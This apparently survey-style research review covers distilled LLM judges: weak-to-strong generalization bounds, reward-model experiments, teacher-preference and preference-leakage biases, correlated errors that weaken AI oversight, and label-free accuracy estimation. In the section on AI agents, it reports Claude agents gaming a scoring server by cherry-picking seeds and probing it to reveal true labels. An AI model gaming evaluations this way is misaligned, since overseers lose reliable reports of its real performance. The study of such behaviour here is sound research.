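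$$D(s,y) \le D(t,y) - D(s,t).$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. This requires several assumptions:

- Training minimises squared error, and the student finds the best possible fit to the teacher over all items, not just over a sample.
- The set of grading rules the student can learn is convex, so if it can learn two rules, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This holds when training adjusts only a model's last linear layer.
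- The truth is within the student's reach, meaning that one of those rules gives every item its true grade.

In the proof, each grading rule is a point and $D$ is the squared distance between points. The rules the student can learn form a convex region that contains the truth $y$, but the teacher $t$ may lie outside it. Training puts the student at $s$, the point in the region closest to the teacher.

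Now move the student a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $s$ towards $y$. Convexity guarantees that it stays inside the region. Its squared distance from the teacher changes by

$$-2\lambda\langle t-s,\; y-s\rangle + \lambda^2 D(s,y),$$

where the angle brackets denote the average product of the two differences. If that average were positive, a small enough step would bring the student closer to the teacher, which is impossible because $s$ is already the closest point. So the lines from $s$ to the teacher and from $s$ to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two, $D(t,y) \ge D(s,t) + D(s,y)$, which rearranges to the result.

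Suppose a teacher grades two answers 5 and 8 out of 10. The student can't tell the answers apart, so it has to give both the same grade, and the closest it can get to the teacher's grades is 6.5. Whether that is an improvement depends on the true grades.

| | Both answers deserve 7 | The answers deserve 5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Teacher's error | 2.5 | 0 |
| Student's error | 0.25 | 2.25 |

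In the first case, the answers differ only in wording. The student can produce the correct grades, and its error is exactly the teacher's error minus the misfit. It does better because it can't reproduce the teacher's mistake. In the second case, the first answer contains a false claim that the student can't detect, so it can't produce the correct grades, and the misfit is entirely the student's error. A developer who sees only the two sets of grades can't tell which case applies.

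Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the bound, with added error terms, for students that can only approximate the truth and that learn from a limited number of labels. The terms due to limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. In their experiments, the gain closely matched the misfit, but checking this required true labels.

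### Relaxing the assumptions

Most judges choose between verdicts and learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises the student for giving the teacher's label a low probability. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to this loss, but its guarantee requires the student to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,t)$, a measure of how far the student's probabilities $s$ are from the teacher's probabilities $t$. Ordinary training instead minimises $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s)$, which reverses the roles of the two models and generally has a different solution.

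They also replace the convexity assumption by averaging the outputs of $k$ models, which adds an error term that shrinks as $k$ grows. In their experiments, 100 simple classifiers on top of one large model were enough. Their guarantee doesn't apply to a typical distilled judge, which is a single model trained by a stronger teacher.

A lower loss also doesn't guarantee more correct verdicts. Suppose a teacher gives the right verdict a probability of 51% on each of two items, while the student gives it 95% on one and 45% on the other. The student has a lower average cross-entropy (0.42 versus 0.67), but it gets only one item right, while the teacher gets both.

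Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop both convexity and the assumption that the truth is within reach. In exchange, their bound has a residual term that can cancel the gain. For squared error, averaged over the randomness of training both models, it is

$$D(s,y) \le D(t,y) - D(s,t) + 2\sqrt{D(s,y)\,D(s,\bar t)}.$$

Here $\bar t$ is the average of all the teachers that could have produced this student, which the paper calls the posterior mean teacher. If the student matches that average, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. The paper proves that this happens in one simple model as the student gets very large. In its experiments, students that learned from the averaged predictions of several teachers, trained on different data, had lower test loss than students with a single teacher.

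This is another form of averaging, and it cancels only the errors that vary from one training run of the teacher to the next.

A developer usually has just one fixed teacher, and then $\bar t$ is the teacher itself. In the second grading case, the residual is $2\sqrt{2.25 \times 2.25} = 4.5$. The bound becomes 0 − 2.25 + 4.5 = 2.25, exactly the student's error, so the residual has more than cancelled the promised gain. In fact, with a fixed teacher the bound guarantees only that

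$$\sqrt{D(s,y)} \le \sqrt{D(t,y)} + \sqrt{D(s,t)}.$$

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this form for models trained on preference data. Here misfit adds to the possible error instead of reducing it. In the first grading case, where the teacher's error was 2.5, the bound allows a student error as high as 9.5. The paper also examines items on which the weak model is unsure and the strong model is confidently wrong. A student that departs from its teacher on such items increases the misfit without gaining accuracy.

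### Reward models since 2023

Newer experiments on judging confirm that students can outperform their teachers, but not reliably. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six preference datasets. They used two pairs of models, each with an eight-billion-parameter student. The Llama student had a one-billion-parameter Llama teacher, and the Qwen3 student had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher. The table gives the student's lead over its teacher after ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points, on test items from the same dataset.

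| Dataset | Llama student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | +1.71 | −3.06 |
| Anthropic Helpful | +3.13 | +0.45 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.74 | −0.41 |
| Anthropic Harmless | +3.09 | +1.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +4.91 | +0.82 |
| RAIL | +1.03 | −0.51 |

Three of the 12 students ended up less accurate than their much smaller teachers. The true labels in UltraFeedback are also AI feedback, so higher accuracy on that dataset means closer agreement with another model.

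PGR is almost useless in some of these comparisons. The Qwen student's gain of 0.45 points on Anthropic Helpful is a PGR of 173%, because the ceiling model was only about a quarter of a point better than the teacher. In five of the 12 settings, the student scored above its ceiling. This is possible because the ceiling is also a trained model, and Cannings and colleagues' result on contested items shows that training on true labels doesn't always produce the better model.

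The paper emphasises that gains on one dataset often fail to carry over to others. Even so, after ordinary fine-tuning, its students beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on datasets that neither model had trained on. Some of these leads were tiny, but two of the three students that lost to their teachers on the dataset they had trained on beat them on both of the others.

A larger student isn't always better. Xu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to label human preference data. Trained on these labels with the ordinary loss, a student with seven billion parameters reached 68.45% accuracy, while one with 14 billion reached only 66.03%. With a loss that handles the teacher's uncertain labels differently, both reached 69.20%.

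*Trust Functions* (2026) gives a similar summary of the field, in which students can surpass weak teachers but still fall short of students trained on true labels. Its own method trains the student only on the teacher's labels that it predicts are correct.

### AI agents take on the problem

The largest gain on a judging task came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a student model to choose the better of two chat replies. The teacher was a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen3 model with four billion. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

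Their methods relied heavily on what the student had already learned. One, with a PGR of 0.78, combined an estimate of each teacher label's reliability with the untrained student's own preference. Another, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the labels that best fitted the student's internal representations of the items. These methods can ignore or override the teacher's labels where they look doubtful, which ordinary distillation cannot do.

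The agents could also game the score. They couldn't see the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. Some tried many random seeds and kept the ones that scored best, while others changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. On the maths task, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student pick the most common answer to each problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team disqualified the hacks it detected.

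The best method also worked on new datasets, with a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. The second method reached 0.75 in maths but reduced performance in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their measure of the model's own preferences was too crude, so the failure may be fixable. So far, the near-perfect result has been shown only on small models.

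### Can a small judge be the strong one?

A distilled judge is usually much smaller than its teacher, so it probably knows less, unlike the student in weak-to-strong generalization. PGR makes no sense if the ceiling, the student's accuracy when trained on true labels, is below the teacher's accuracy. Suppose the teacher is right on 85% of items, a small model trained on true labels on 80%, and the same small model trained on the teacher's labels on 78%. The student is the worst of the three, yet its PGR is (78 − 85)/(80 − 85), or 140%. Training the small model on true labels is still a useful check, because if it can't beat the teacher even with true labels, it is unlikely to do so with the teacher's labels.

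*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from pretraining, in which models learn to predict ordinary text. Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of real text and the predictions of various teachers. Even some smaller and less trained teachers made the student better than the same student trained without a teacher. But this doesn't show that the student outgrew those teachers, because it may have been better than them even without their help. The strongest teacher, with eight billion parameters, improved the student's accuracy on standard tests by 2.8% on average, but the student would have needed an improvement of about 16% to match that teacher.

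A strong student doesn't have to be large, though. The one in the agents' experiment had four billion parameters, half as many as LinkedIn's distilled judge, and counted as strong because it could do the task better than its teacher. A recent small model may contain more knowledge about some subjects than GPT-3.5, which labelled PandaLM's training data in 2023. Charikar and colleagues also found that when data are scarce, a less expressive model can learn a better representation and should then count as the strong one.

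A student can outperform its teacher without any extra knowledge. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a simple kind of regression that a student that penalizes complicated solutions more strongly can make up for its teacher's overfitting. This could matter for a teacher fine-tuned on a few thousand human verdicts, but it is less obviously relevant to a large general model that grades from a written rubric.

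A student of any size can outperform its teacher only by disagreeing with it, and its lead can't exceed the rate at which they disagree. Yet developers of distilled judges usually train for agreement with the teacher, pick the version that agrees most and report high agreement as a success.

The researchers in these studies could detect a gain only because they had true labels that they withheld from the student. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true labels so often that they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks to guard against fooling themselves. If the students had been scored against their teachers' labels instead, the same gains would have counted as errors. The better of AlexNet's two students was 7.6 points more accurate than AlexNet, so it could have scored at most 92.4% against AlexNet's labels.

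## Which errors do student and teacher share, and can other models reveal them?

A student scored against its teacher's labels gets credit for every mistake the two share, and a developer is least likely to find those mistakes. On the train question, a student that prefers Answer B agrees with the recorded label, so nobody has a reason to look at the item again, whereas someone might check the disagreement if the student preferred Answer A.

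Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, describes this asymmetry in general terms. Two judges who disagree about an item can't both be perfect, but if they agree on every item, you can't rule out any evaluation of them, because both could be right every time or wrong every time.

### A taste for the teacher's own writing

Language models tend to prefer answers they wrote themselves. Liu and colleagues tested whether a student learns its teacher's preference from the teacher's labels. They call the result teacher preference bias, where a student favours its teacher's answers much more often than their quality justifies.

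Researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on one set of answer pairs, once with GPT-4's verdicts and written reasons and once with GPT-3.5's. They then tested both students on trick pairs from the OffsetBias dataset, where random guessing would score 50%. In every pair they used, GPT-4 had written the worse answer, following instructions to go off topic, leave things out or include factual errors, and another model had written the better one.

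| Judge | MT-Bench (human labels) | OffsetBias trick pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 57.1% | 32.2% |
| Taught by GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 26.9% |
| Taught by GPT-4 | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Taught by GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as assistant | 71.5% | 39.1% |
| Taught by GPT-4, with Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | 71.6% | 37.3% |

Without an assistant, GPT-4's student was the best of the first three judges on MT-Bench and the worst on the trick pairs. GPT-4 didn't create this weakness, since the untrained model already scored well below 50% on those pairs. Training on GPT-3.5's labels also made the weakness worse, so the gap of almost nine points between the two students is a better estimate of what GPT-4's labels added. Some of that gap could reflect a general preference for polished writing, because GPT-4 wrote all the wrong answers. The comparison also doesn't include GPT-4's own verdicts, so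 it doesn't prove that teacher and student fail on the same pairs.

The teacher's written reasons seem to pass part of its bias to the student. Liu and colleagues kept only the training items on which both teachers chose the same answer, so the students' training data differed only in the reasons. GPT-4's student still scored lower on the trick pairs, at 18.0% compared with 23.0% for the other teacher's student. GPT-4 often praised citations and depth in its reasons, and its student could miss that an answer was off topic.

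Their remedy adds an assistant, a cheaper model without the same preference for GPT-4's answers. A separate model, trained on items where teacher and assistant agree, discards training items whose two answers seem too close in quality. The assistant then lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's reason to reflect them. Together, these steps roughly doubled the student's score on the trick pairs, though it remained below 50%. Used alone, rewriting the reasons led to a higher score on these pairs (33.5%) than filtering the training items (27.4%).

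The gain is fragile. The score fell from 39.1% to 27.7% with a looser filter and to 23.9% with a stricter one. A student trained only on the Qwen assistant's labels scored 36.0%, so changing the teacher worked almost as well as the full remedy on this test.

### Answers from the teacher's relatives

A judge can also favour answers from other models that learned from its teacher. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a judge overrates a model because the judge is related to the source of that model's training data. The judge and the source may be the same model, both may belong to one family, such as OpenAI's GPT models, or one may have been trained from the other, as a distilled evaluator is from its teacher.

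The students in these experiments write answers instead of grading them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the copies' answers and judged which were better.

The preference leakage score measures how much more each judge favours its own student than another judge does. With Mistral-7B students, GPT-4o judged its own student better than Gemini's 60% of the time, while Gemini judged GPT-4o's student better only 40% of the time. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The figures for Gemini's student are the same, 60% from Gemini and 40% from GPT-4o, so the score for the pair is 20%.

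| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

Using a sibling of the writer as judge reduced the leakage without removing it. For GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero even when each judged its own student. A score near zero doesn't rule out a shared bias, because the score only compares the two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrate the same style, neither will seem to favour its own student.

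Asking the judges to identify their own students' answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because they did no better, or only slightly better, than chance. A small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. After another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### People who see the verdict first

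Human checkers can add a teacher's errors to an answer key that is supposed to be independent. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some with suggested labels from GPT-4 or Llama and others without. The annotators who saw suggestions followed them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly, and the models scored significantly higher when these labels were used as the answer key.

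The annotators didn't seem to be rushing. Those with suggestions took longer per excerpt (66 to 91 seconds in the main set, compared with 54 for those without), partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others and reported more confidence in their answers. But the themes were a matter of interpretation, and people may be less likely to follow a wrong suggestion when they can check it, as with a train's arrival time.

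*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a much smaller effect. Two annotators checked a model's emotion labels for 40 texts, and their agreement with the model was between 70% and 80%. Agreement fell only slightly when they worked without seeing the model's labels, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. This is weak evidence against anchoring, because there were only two annotators and they had already spent a round checking the same model's labels.

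### Errors that unrelated models share

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text with similar methods. Developers don't prevent this by keeping models related to the teacher out of the test and labeling it blind.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on HELM both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. A Google model and one from the company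 Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its similarity measure resembles Cohen's kappa, but subtracts the agreement that two models with the observed accuracies would reach if their errors were independent. Judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

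*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about current judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better answer on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two judges that each err on 8% of items would both be wrong on 0.6% of items if their errors were independent, but on nearly 5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

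Some of that overlap may come from errors in the answer key, because judges that answer a mislabelled item correctly are all scored as wrong. The audit described earlier found that at least 1.6% of RewardBench 2's items are mislabelled. These errors could explain a good part of the overlap, but probably not most of it unless the audit missed many others.

Training two students separately doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed, and the judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. The students trained on Prometheus's labels also graded almost alike.

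### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians can estimate judges' accuracy from their votes alone. Latent-class methods treat the true answer as a hidden variable and estimate the accuracies that best explain how often the judges agree. Dawid and Skene published a well-known version in 1979 to estimate doctors' error rates. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority verdicts, estimates each judge's error rates from them, uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two diagnostic tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different disease rates and each test has the same error rates in both populations.

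The basic versions assume that errors are independent given the truth. Knowing that one judge is wrong on an item then tells you nothing about whether another is wrong on it too. Take three judges who choose between two answers, and suppose each is equally accurate whichever answer is better. If $a_i$ is the accuracy of judge $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is how often judges $i$ and $j$ agree, independence gives

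$$A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2A_{ij}-1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

There are three pairs of judges and three unknown accuracies. Solving for the first judge gives

$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}.$$

If the judges are better than chance, the positive square root gives the accuracy without anyone seeing a correct answer.

Suppose the judges are a teacher, two of its students and an outsider. The teacher and students share a preference for visible working, which leads to the wrong verdict on 20% of items. Each follows this preference on 95% of items and departs from it at random on the rest. The outsider is right on 90% of items, and its errors are independent of theirs. On the train question, the teacher and students all choose B and outvote the outsider, which correctly chooses A. On about 15% of all items, the outsider is right but is outvoted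 three to one.

Any two of the related judges agree on 90.5% of items, and each agrees with the unrelated judge on 71.6%. These agreement rates give the following estimates.

| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 77% | 95% |
| Each student | 77% | 95% |
| Outsider | 90% | 74% |

The method has ranked the judges in the wrong order because it measured how often each judge agrees with the shared preference. Once you know the verdict that preference gives, the judges differ only at random, so the method can treat that verdict as the truth and still fit the votes perfectly.

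Dawid and Skene's method can also go wrong with real judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The method was right on 70.7% of items in one dataset, while a simple majority vote was right on 72.0%. On another dataset, with a different reasoning task, the method was right on 89.5% and the vote on 88.7%.

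### What tests for dependence can detect

Dependence between judges' errors can sometimes be detected from their votes alone. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) solves a more general version of the three-judge problem, in which a judge's accuracy can depend on which of the two answers is correct. On a finite set of items, the share whose true answer is A must be a ratio of whole numbers. If the formula for that share gives a square root that doesn't simplify to such a ratio, the judges' errors were not independent on those items. However, real judges' errors almost always have some small correlation, so this test would reject independence for nearly every group.

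Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues therefore suggest comparing trios. Four judges form four trios, and each trio gives its own estimates. They conjecture that if all four trios give consistent estimates, the judges' errors are uncorrelated. The invented example counts against this conjecture. The related judges share most of their errors, yet if the votes fall exactly in the stated proportions, every trio gives 95% for the related judges and 74% for the outsider.

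Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, lists four signs that the independence assumption has failed: the equations have no solution, or the estimates contain imaginary numbers, fall outside 0 to 100%, or contain a square root that doesn't simplify. These signs are useful because scoring judges against their own majority vote always produces plausible percentages, however wrong they are. But correlated judges can also produce votes that independent judges could have produced. Corrada-Emmanuel calls these "blind spots" and expects exact ones to be rare, though estimates near them can be badly wrong. Blind spots may be more common among students of one teacher, since each student is roughly a noisy copy of the same preferences.

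*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) presents a later test that makes no assumption about whether graders' errors are independent. In the paper, two graders compared 25 pairs of answers and disagreed on nine. The test goes through every possible mix of true verdicts (first answer better, second better, or tie) and checks whether both graders could be right more than half the time on each kind of verdict. No mix allowed this, so at least one grader had failed that standard. The test can't identify which one failed, and it gives no warning when all the graders agree on a wrong verdict.

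If a student matches its teacher on 95% of two-way choices, the same logic shows only that they can't both be more than 97.5% accurate.

### Do juries from different families help?

Many researchers address these problems by replacing the single judge with a panel of models from different companies, hoping that their different biases will cancel out. Kohli cites a 2024 proposal called PoLL, in which panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges across six datasets. The preference leakage results also support excluding models related to the teacher.

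In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) used a jury of models from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral to grade small models that summarise news. The jury excluded the main teacher's and student's model families. When Chaganti gave it 30 summaries paired with the wrong articles, it accepted none of them as faithful. This check shows that the jury catches gross errors, but Chaganti points out that the check doesn't test whether the jury would catch a plausible invented detail in an otherwise correct summary. The study had no human labels, so it measured the accuracy of news categories against the jury's own consensus.

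Kohli's results show how little independence different company names can buy. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Kohli's nine judges came from seven families and had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. The three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the figure fell to 1.9.

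The panel also had no real advantage over its best member. On one dataset it was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and on another it was right on 77.7%, against 84.2%. This is consistent with PoLL's results, since a panel can beat a typical judge and still lose to the best one. Nobody can identify the best judge without true labels. People often disagreed about Kohli's items, which might make the judges' errors look more alike than they would on clearer questions. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

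Mixing strong and weak models may make a panel's errors more independent than mixing brands does. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading commercial judges and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six commercial ones raised the panel from 1.9 effective votes to 3.8, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only the GPT, Claude and Grok judges was more accurate, at 93.3%.

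Hossain and colleagues also found real cases of related judges outvoting correct ones. In their panel of ten open judges, the majority was wrong on 319 pairs from RewardBench 2. Removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors made the majority right on 104 of those pairs.

A jury can still have this problem when its judges' votes are only weakly correlated. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on 20% of pairs, choosing pairs where judges swayed by answer order strongly backed the answer that the reversal would make wrong. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the jury seem more independent, but its majority was wrong more often.

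A jury of models from outside the teacher's family is still a better check on a student than the teacher's own labels, because it can expose preferences specific to that family. It helps least with errors that most language models share. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items in the first dataset and wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

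## How do distilled evaluators fare on labels their teacher did not write?

On labels written by people, distilled evaluators usually score close to their teachers. The students published in 2026 score slightly lower than their teachers. Some older students score higher, but most of those learned from something besides the teacher's verdicts.

The recent cases are How2Judge, the student from *How2Everything*, and the search judge that Le and colleagues built for LinkedIn. The older students were trained for narrower tasks. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, trained a language model to read chest X-ray reports and record which conditions each report mentions. Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, trained one to detect summaries that contradict their source article. The classifier in *HarmBench* (2024), a test of how well chatbots resist misuse, decides whether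 a reply carries out a harmful request.

| Student | Teacher | Who made the test labels | Teacher's score | Student's score | Test items | Does the gap exceed sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How2Judge, 8 billion parameters | GPT-5 | Majority of three paid annotators | 83.0% agreement | 80.5% | 200 | No |
| LinkedIn job search judge, 8 billion | GPT-o3 | Product experts | 0.76 weighted kappa | 0.72 | A few hundred | Unknown |
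| LinkedIn people search judge, 8 billion | GPT-o3 | Product experts, with some labels corrected after the teacher disagreed | 0.77 weighted kappa | 0.73 | A few hundred | Unknown |
| TrueTeacher student, 11 billion | FLAN-PaLM, 540 billion | People, in five public datasets | 84.9 ROC-AUC | 87.8 | Five datasets | Probably |
| HarmBench classifier, 13 billion | GPT-4 | People | 88.4% agreement, with another team's prompt | 93.2% | About 600 | Yes, but the teacher used a different prompt |
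| CheXbert's model, teacher's labels only | CheXpert, a rule-based program | Radiologists | 0.743 F1 | 0.755 | 687 | Probably not |
| CheXbert's final model, with expert labels added | CheXpert | Radiologists | 0.743 F1 | 0.798 | 687 | Yes |

### The students from 2026

GPT-5 matched the human majority on 166 of the 200 sets of instructions, and its student, How2Judge, matched it on 161. The two judges gave the same verdict on 181. Because the only verdicts are "has failure" and "no failure", exactly one judge must have matched the majority on each of the other 19, GPT-5 on 12 and How2Judge on 7. If the judges were equally good, a split at least that uneven would turn up in about 36% of such tests. The results are compatible with How2Judge being anywhere from almost seven points worse than GPT-5 to about two points better.

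By the same figures, How2Judge repeated 27 of GPT-5's 34 errors, avoided the other 7 and added 12 of its own, where an error is a departure from the human majority. If the two judges' errors were independent, they would have coincided on about 7 items. Most language models would probably make some of the shared errors, and the annotators may have been wrong on some items. The task is hard for people too, as a single annotator matched the others on 84.7% to 88.5% of items.

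Most of How2Judge's extra errors, compared with GPT-5, were missed failures. The annotators found a critical failure in 98 of the sets, of which GPT-5 caught 82 and How2Judge 78. Of the 102 sets without one, GPT-5 judged 84 correctly and How2Judge 83. GPT-5's score may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose it as the teacher after it scored highest of five models on these same 200 items.

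LinkedIn's student trails its teacher by 0.04 on both job and people searches, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises a grade more the further it lies from the expert's. Two experts' agreement with each other was 0.78 on job searches and 0.83 on people searches, so the student is not far from human performance. Le and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the student trails in both products, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

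Their answer key for people search is only partly independent of the teacher. When GPT-o3's grade differed from an expert's, the team read the model's reasoning and corrected the expert's grade if the experts accepted that reasoning. GPT-o3 often found evidence in a long profile that a person had overlooked, so these corrections probably improved the key. They also raised the teacher's kappa from 0.67 to 0.71. But they did not fix items where the expert and the teacher made the same mistake.

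The team then revised the written grading policy until the teacher reached 0.77. It also used the expert examples to guide changes to the student, such as updating all its weights instead of a small set of added ones, and the student's kappa on people searches rose from 0.54 to 0.73. Because both judges were adjusted so much against a few hundred examples, they may do somewhat worse on new queries.

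### What TrueTeacher's student had besides its teacher

The TrueTeacher student had a higher ROC-AUC than FLAN-PaLM, a Google model about fifty times its size, on all five test sets. ROC-AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, multiplied here by 100. Gekhman and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but if the two judges were equally good, the student would have only about a 1 in 32 chance of leading on all five sets.

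The student also learned from ANLI, a public dataset in which people labelled whether one text follows from another. Comparing results for the same base model trained on different datasets helps separate the effects of each dataset.

| Judge | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| FLAN-PaLM, the teacher | 84.9 |
| Student trained on ANLI only | 82.0 |
| Student trained on 100,000 teacher labels only | 85.2 |
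| Student trained on ANLI and 100,000 teacher labels | 86.4 |
| Student trained on ANLI and 1.4 million teacher labels | 87.8 |

The student matched its teacher when trained only on the teacher's labels. Adding human labels from ANLI raised its score by 1.2 points, and increasing the number of teacher labels raised it by another 1.4. Nobody trained the student on all 1.4 million teacher labels without ANLI, so it isn't clear how well it would have done with those labels alone. The teacher, FLAN-PaLM, had also learned from some human labels, since its training included tasks of the same type as ANLI.

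Gekhman and colleagues attribute the student's lead to specialisation, because it does only one task and was trained on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The scores support this explanation. The student led by 4.2 and 4.8 points on the two test sets that draw only on those news sources, but by 1.3 and 2.1 points on the two that draw only on XSum, a different news collection. The student's capacity matters too, because a much smaller version trained on ANLI and 100,000 teacher labels scored only 81.9, below the teacher.

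Training may also have helped by averaging out random errors in the labels. The researchers asked FLAN-PaLM to verify its own labels and dropped the doubtful ones. The remaining labels were more accurate, but the student trained on them was no better. That would make sense if the discarded errors were mostly random ones that training could already average out.

The teacher's errors were mostly of one kind, though. Specialists checked 100 of FLAN-PaLM's labels, half "consistent" and half "inconsistent", and found 11 mistakes. Ten of these were summaries labeled "consistent" that contained a factual error. About two thirds of the full dataset is labeled "consistent", so the overall accuracy of the labels is probably closer to 86% than to the 89% in the sample.

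ROC-AUC can't show whether the student inherited this leniency. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same bonus to every summary's score leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, a better-chosen pass mark can't explain the student's lead. A developer who uses the student to accept or reject summaries needs to know its error rates at a particular pass mark, and the average of 87.8 doesn't give them.

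### A prompt that belonged to someone else

The HarmBench classifier judges 29 more items correctly than GPT-4 out of about 600, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The least favourable case for the classifier is that the two judges never erred on the same item. Even then, the classifier would have been right in 70 of their disagreements and GPT-4 in 41, and two equally accurate judges would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

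But the GPT-4 in this comparison used a prompt that another research team had written for its own tests. The student's actual teacher was GPT-4 with prompts that the HarmBench researchers had written and tuned on these same 600 items. They don't report that teacher's score. In the caption of their results table, they describe the student's performance only as "comparable to GPT-4", though in the text they say that it surpasses earlier classifiers, including those based on GPT-4.

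The tuned prompts contained HarmBench's own rules for what counts, including that a harmful reply doesn't count if it has nothing to do with the request. The researchers tested such mismatches by pairing requests with harmful replies to other requests. The student judged 93.4% of them correctly, compared with 78.7% for GPT-4 with the borrowed prompt. On ordinary harmless replies, GPT-4 scored 100% and the student 98.0%. We would expect these results if the student's main advantage was knowing the rules, which were also in the teacher's own prompts.

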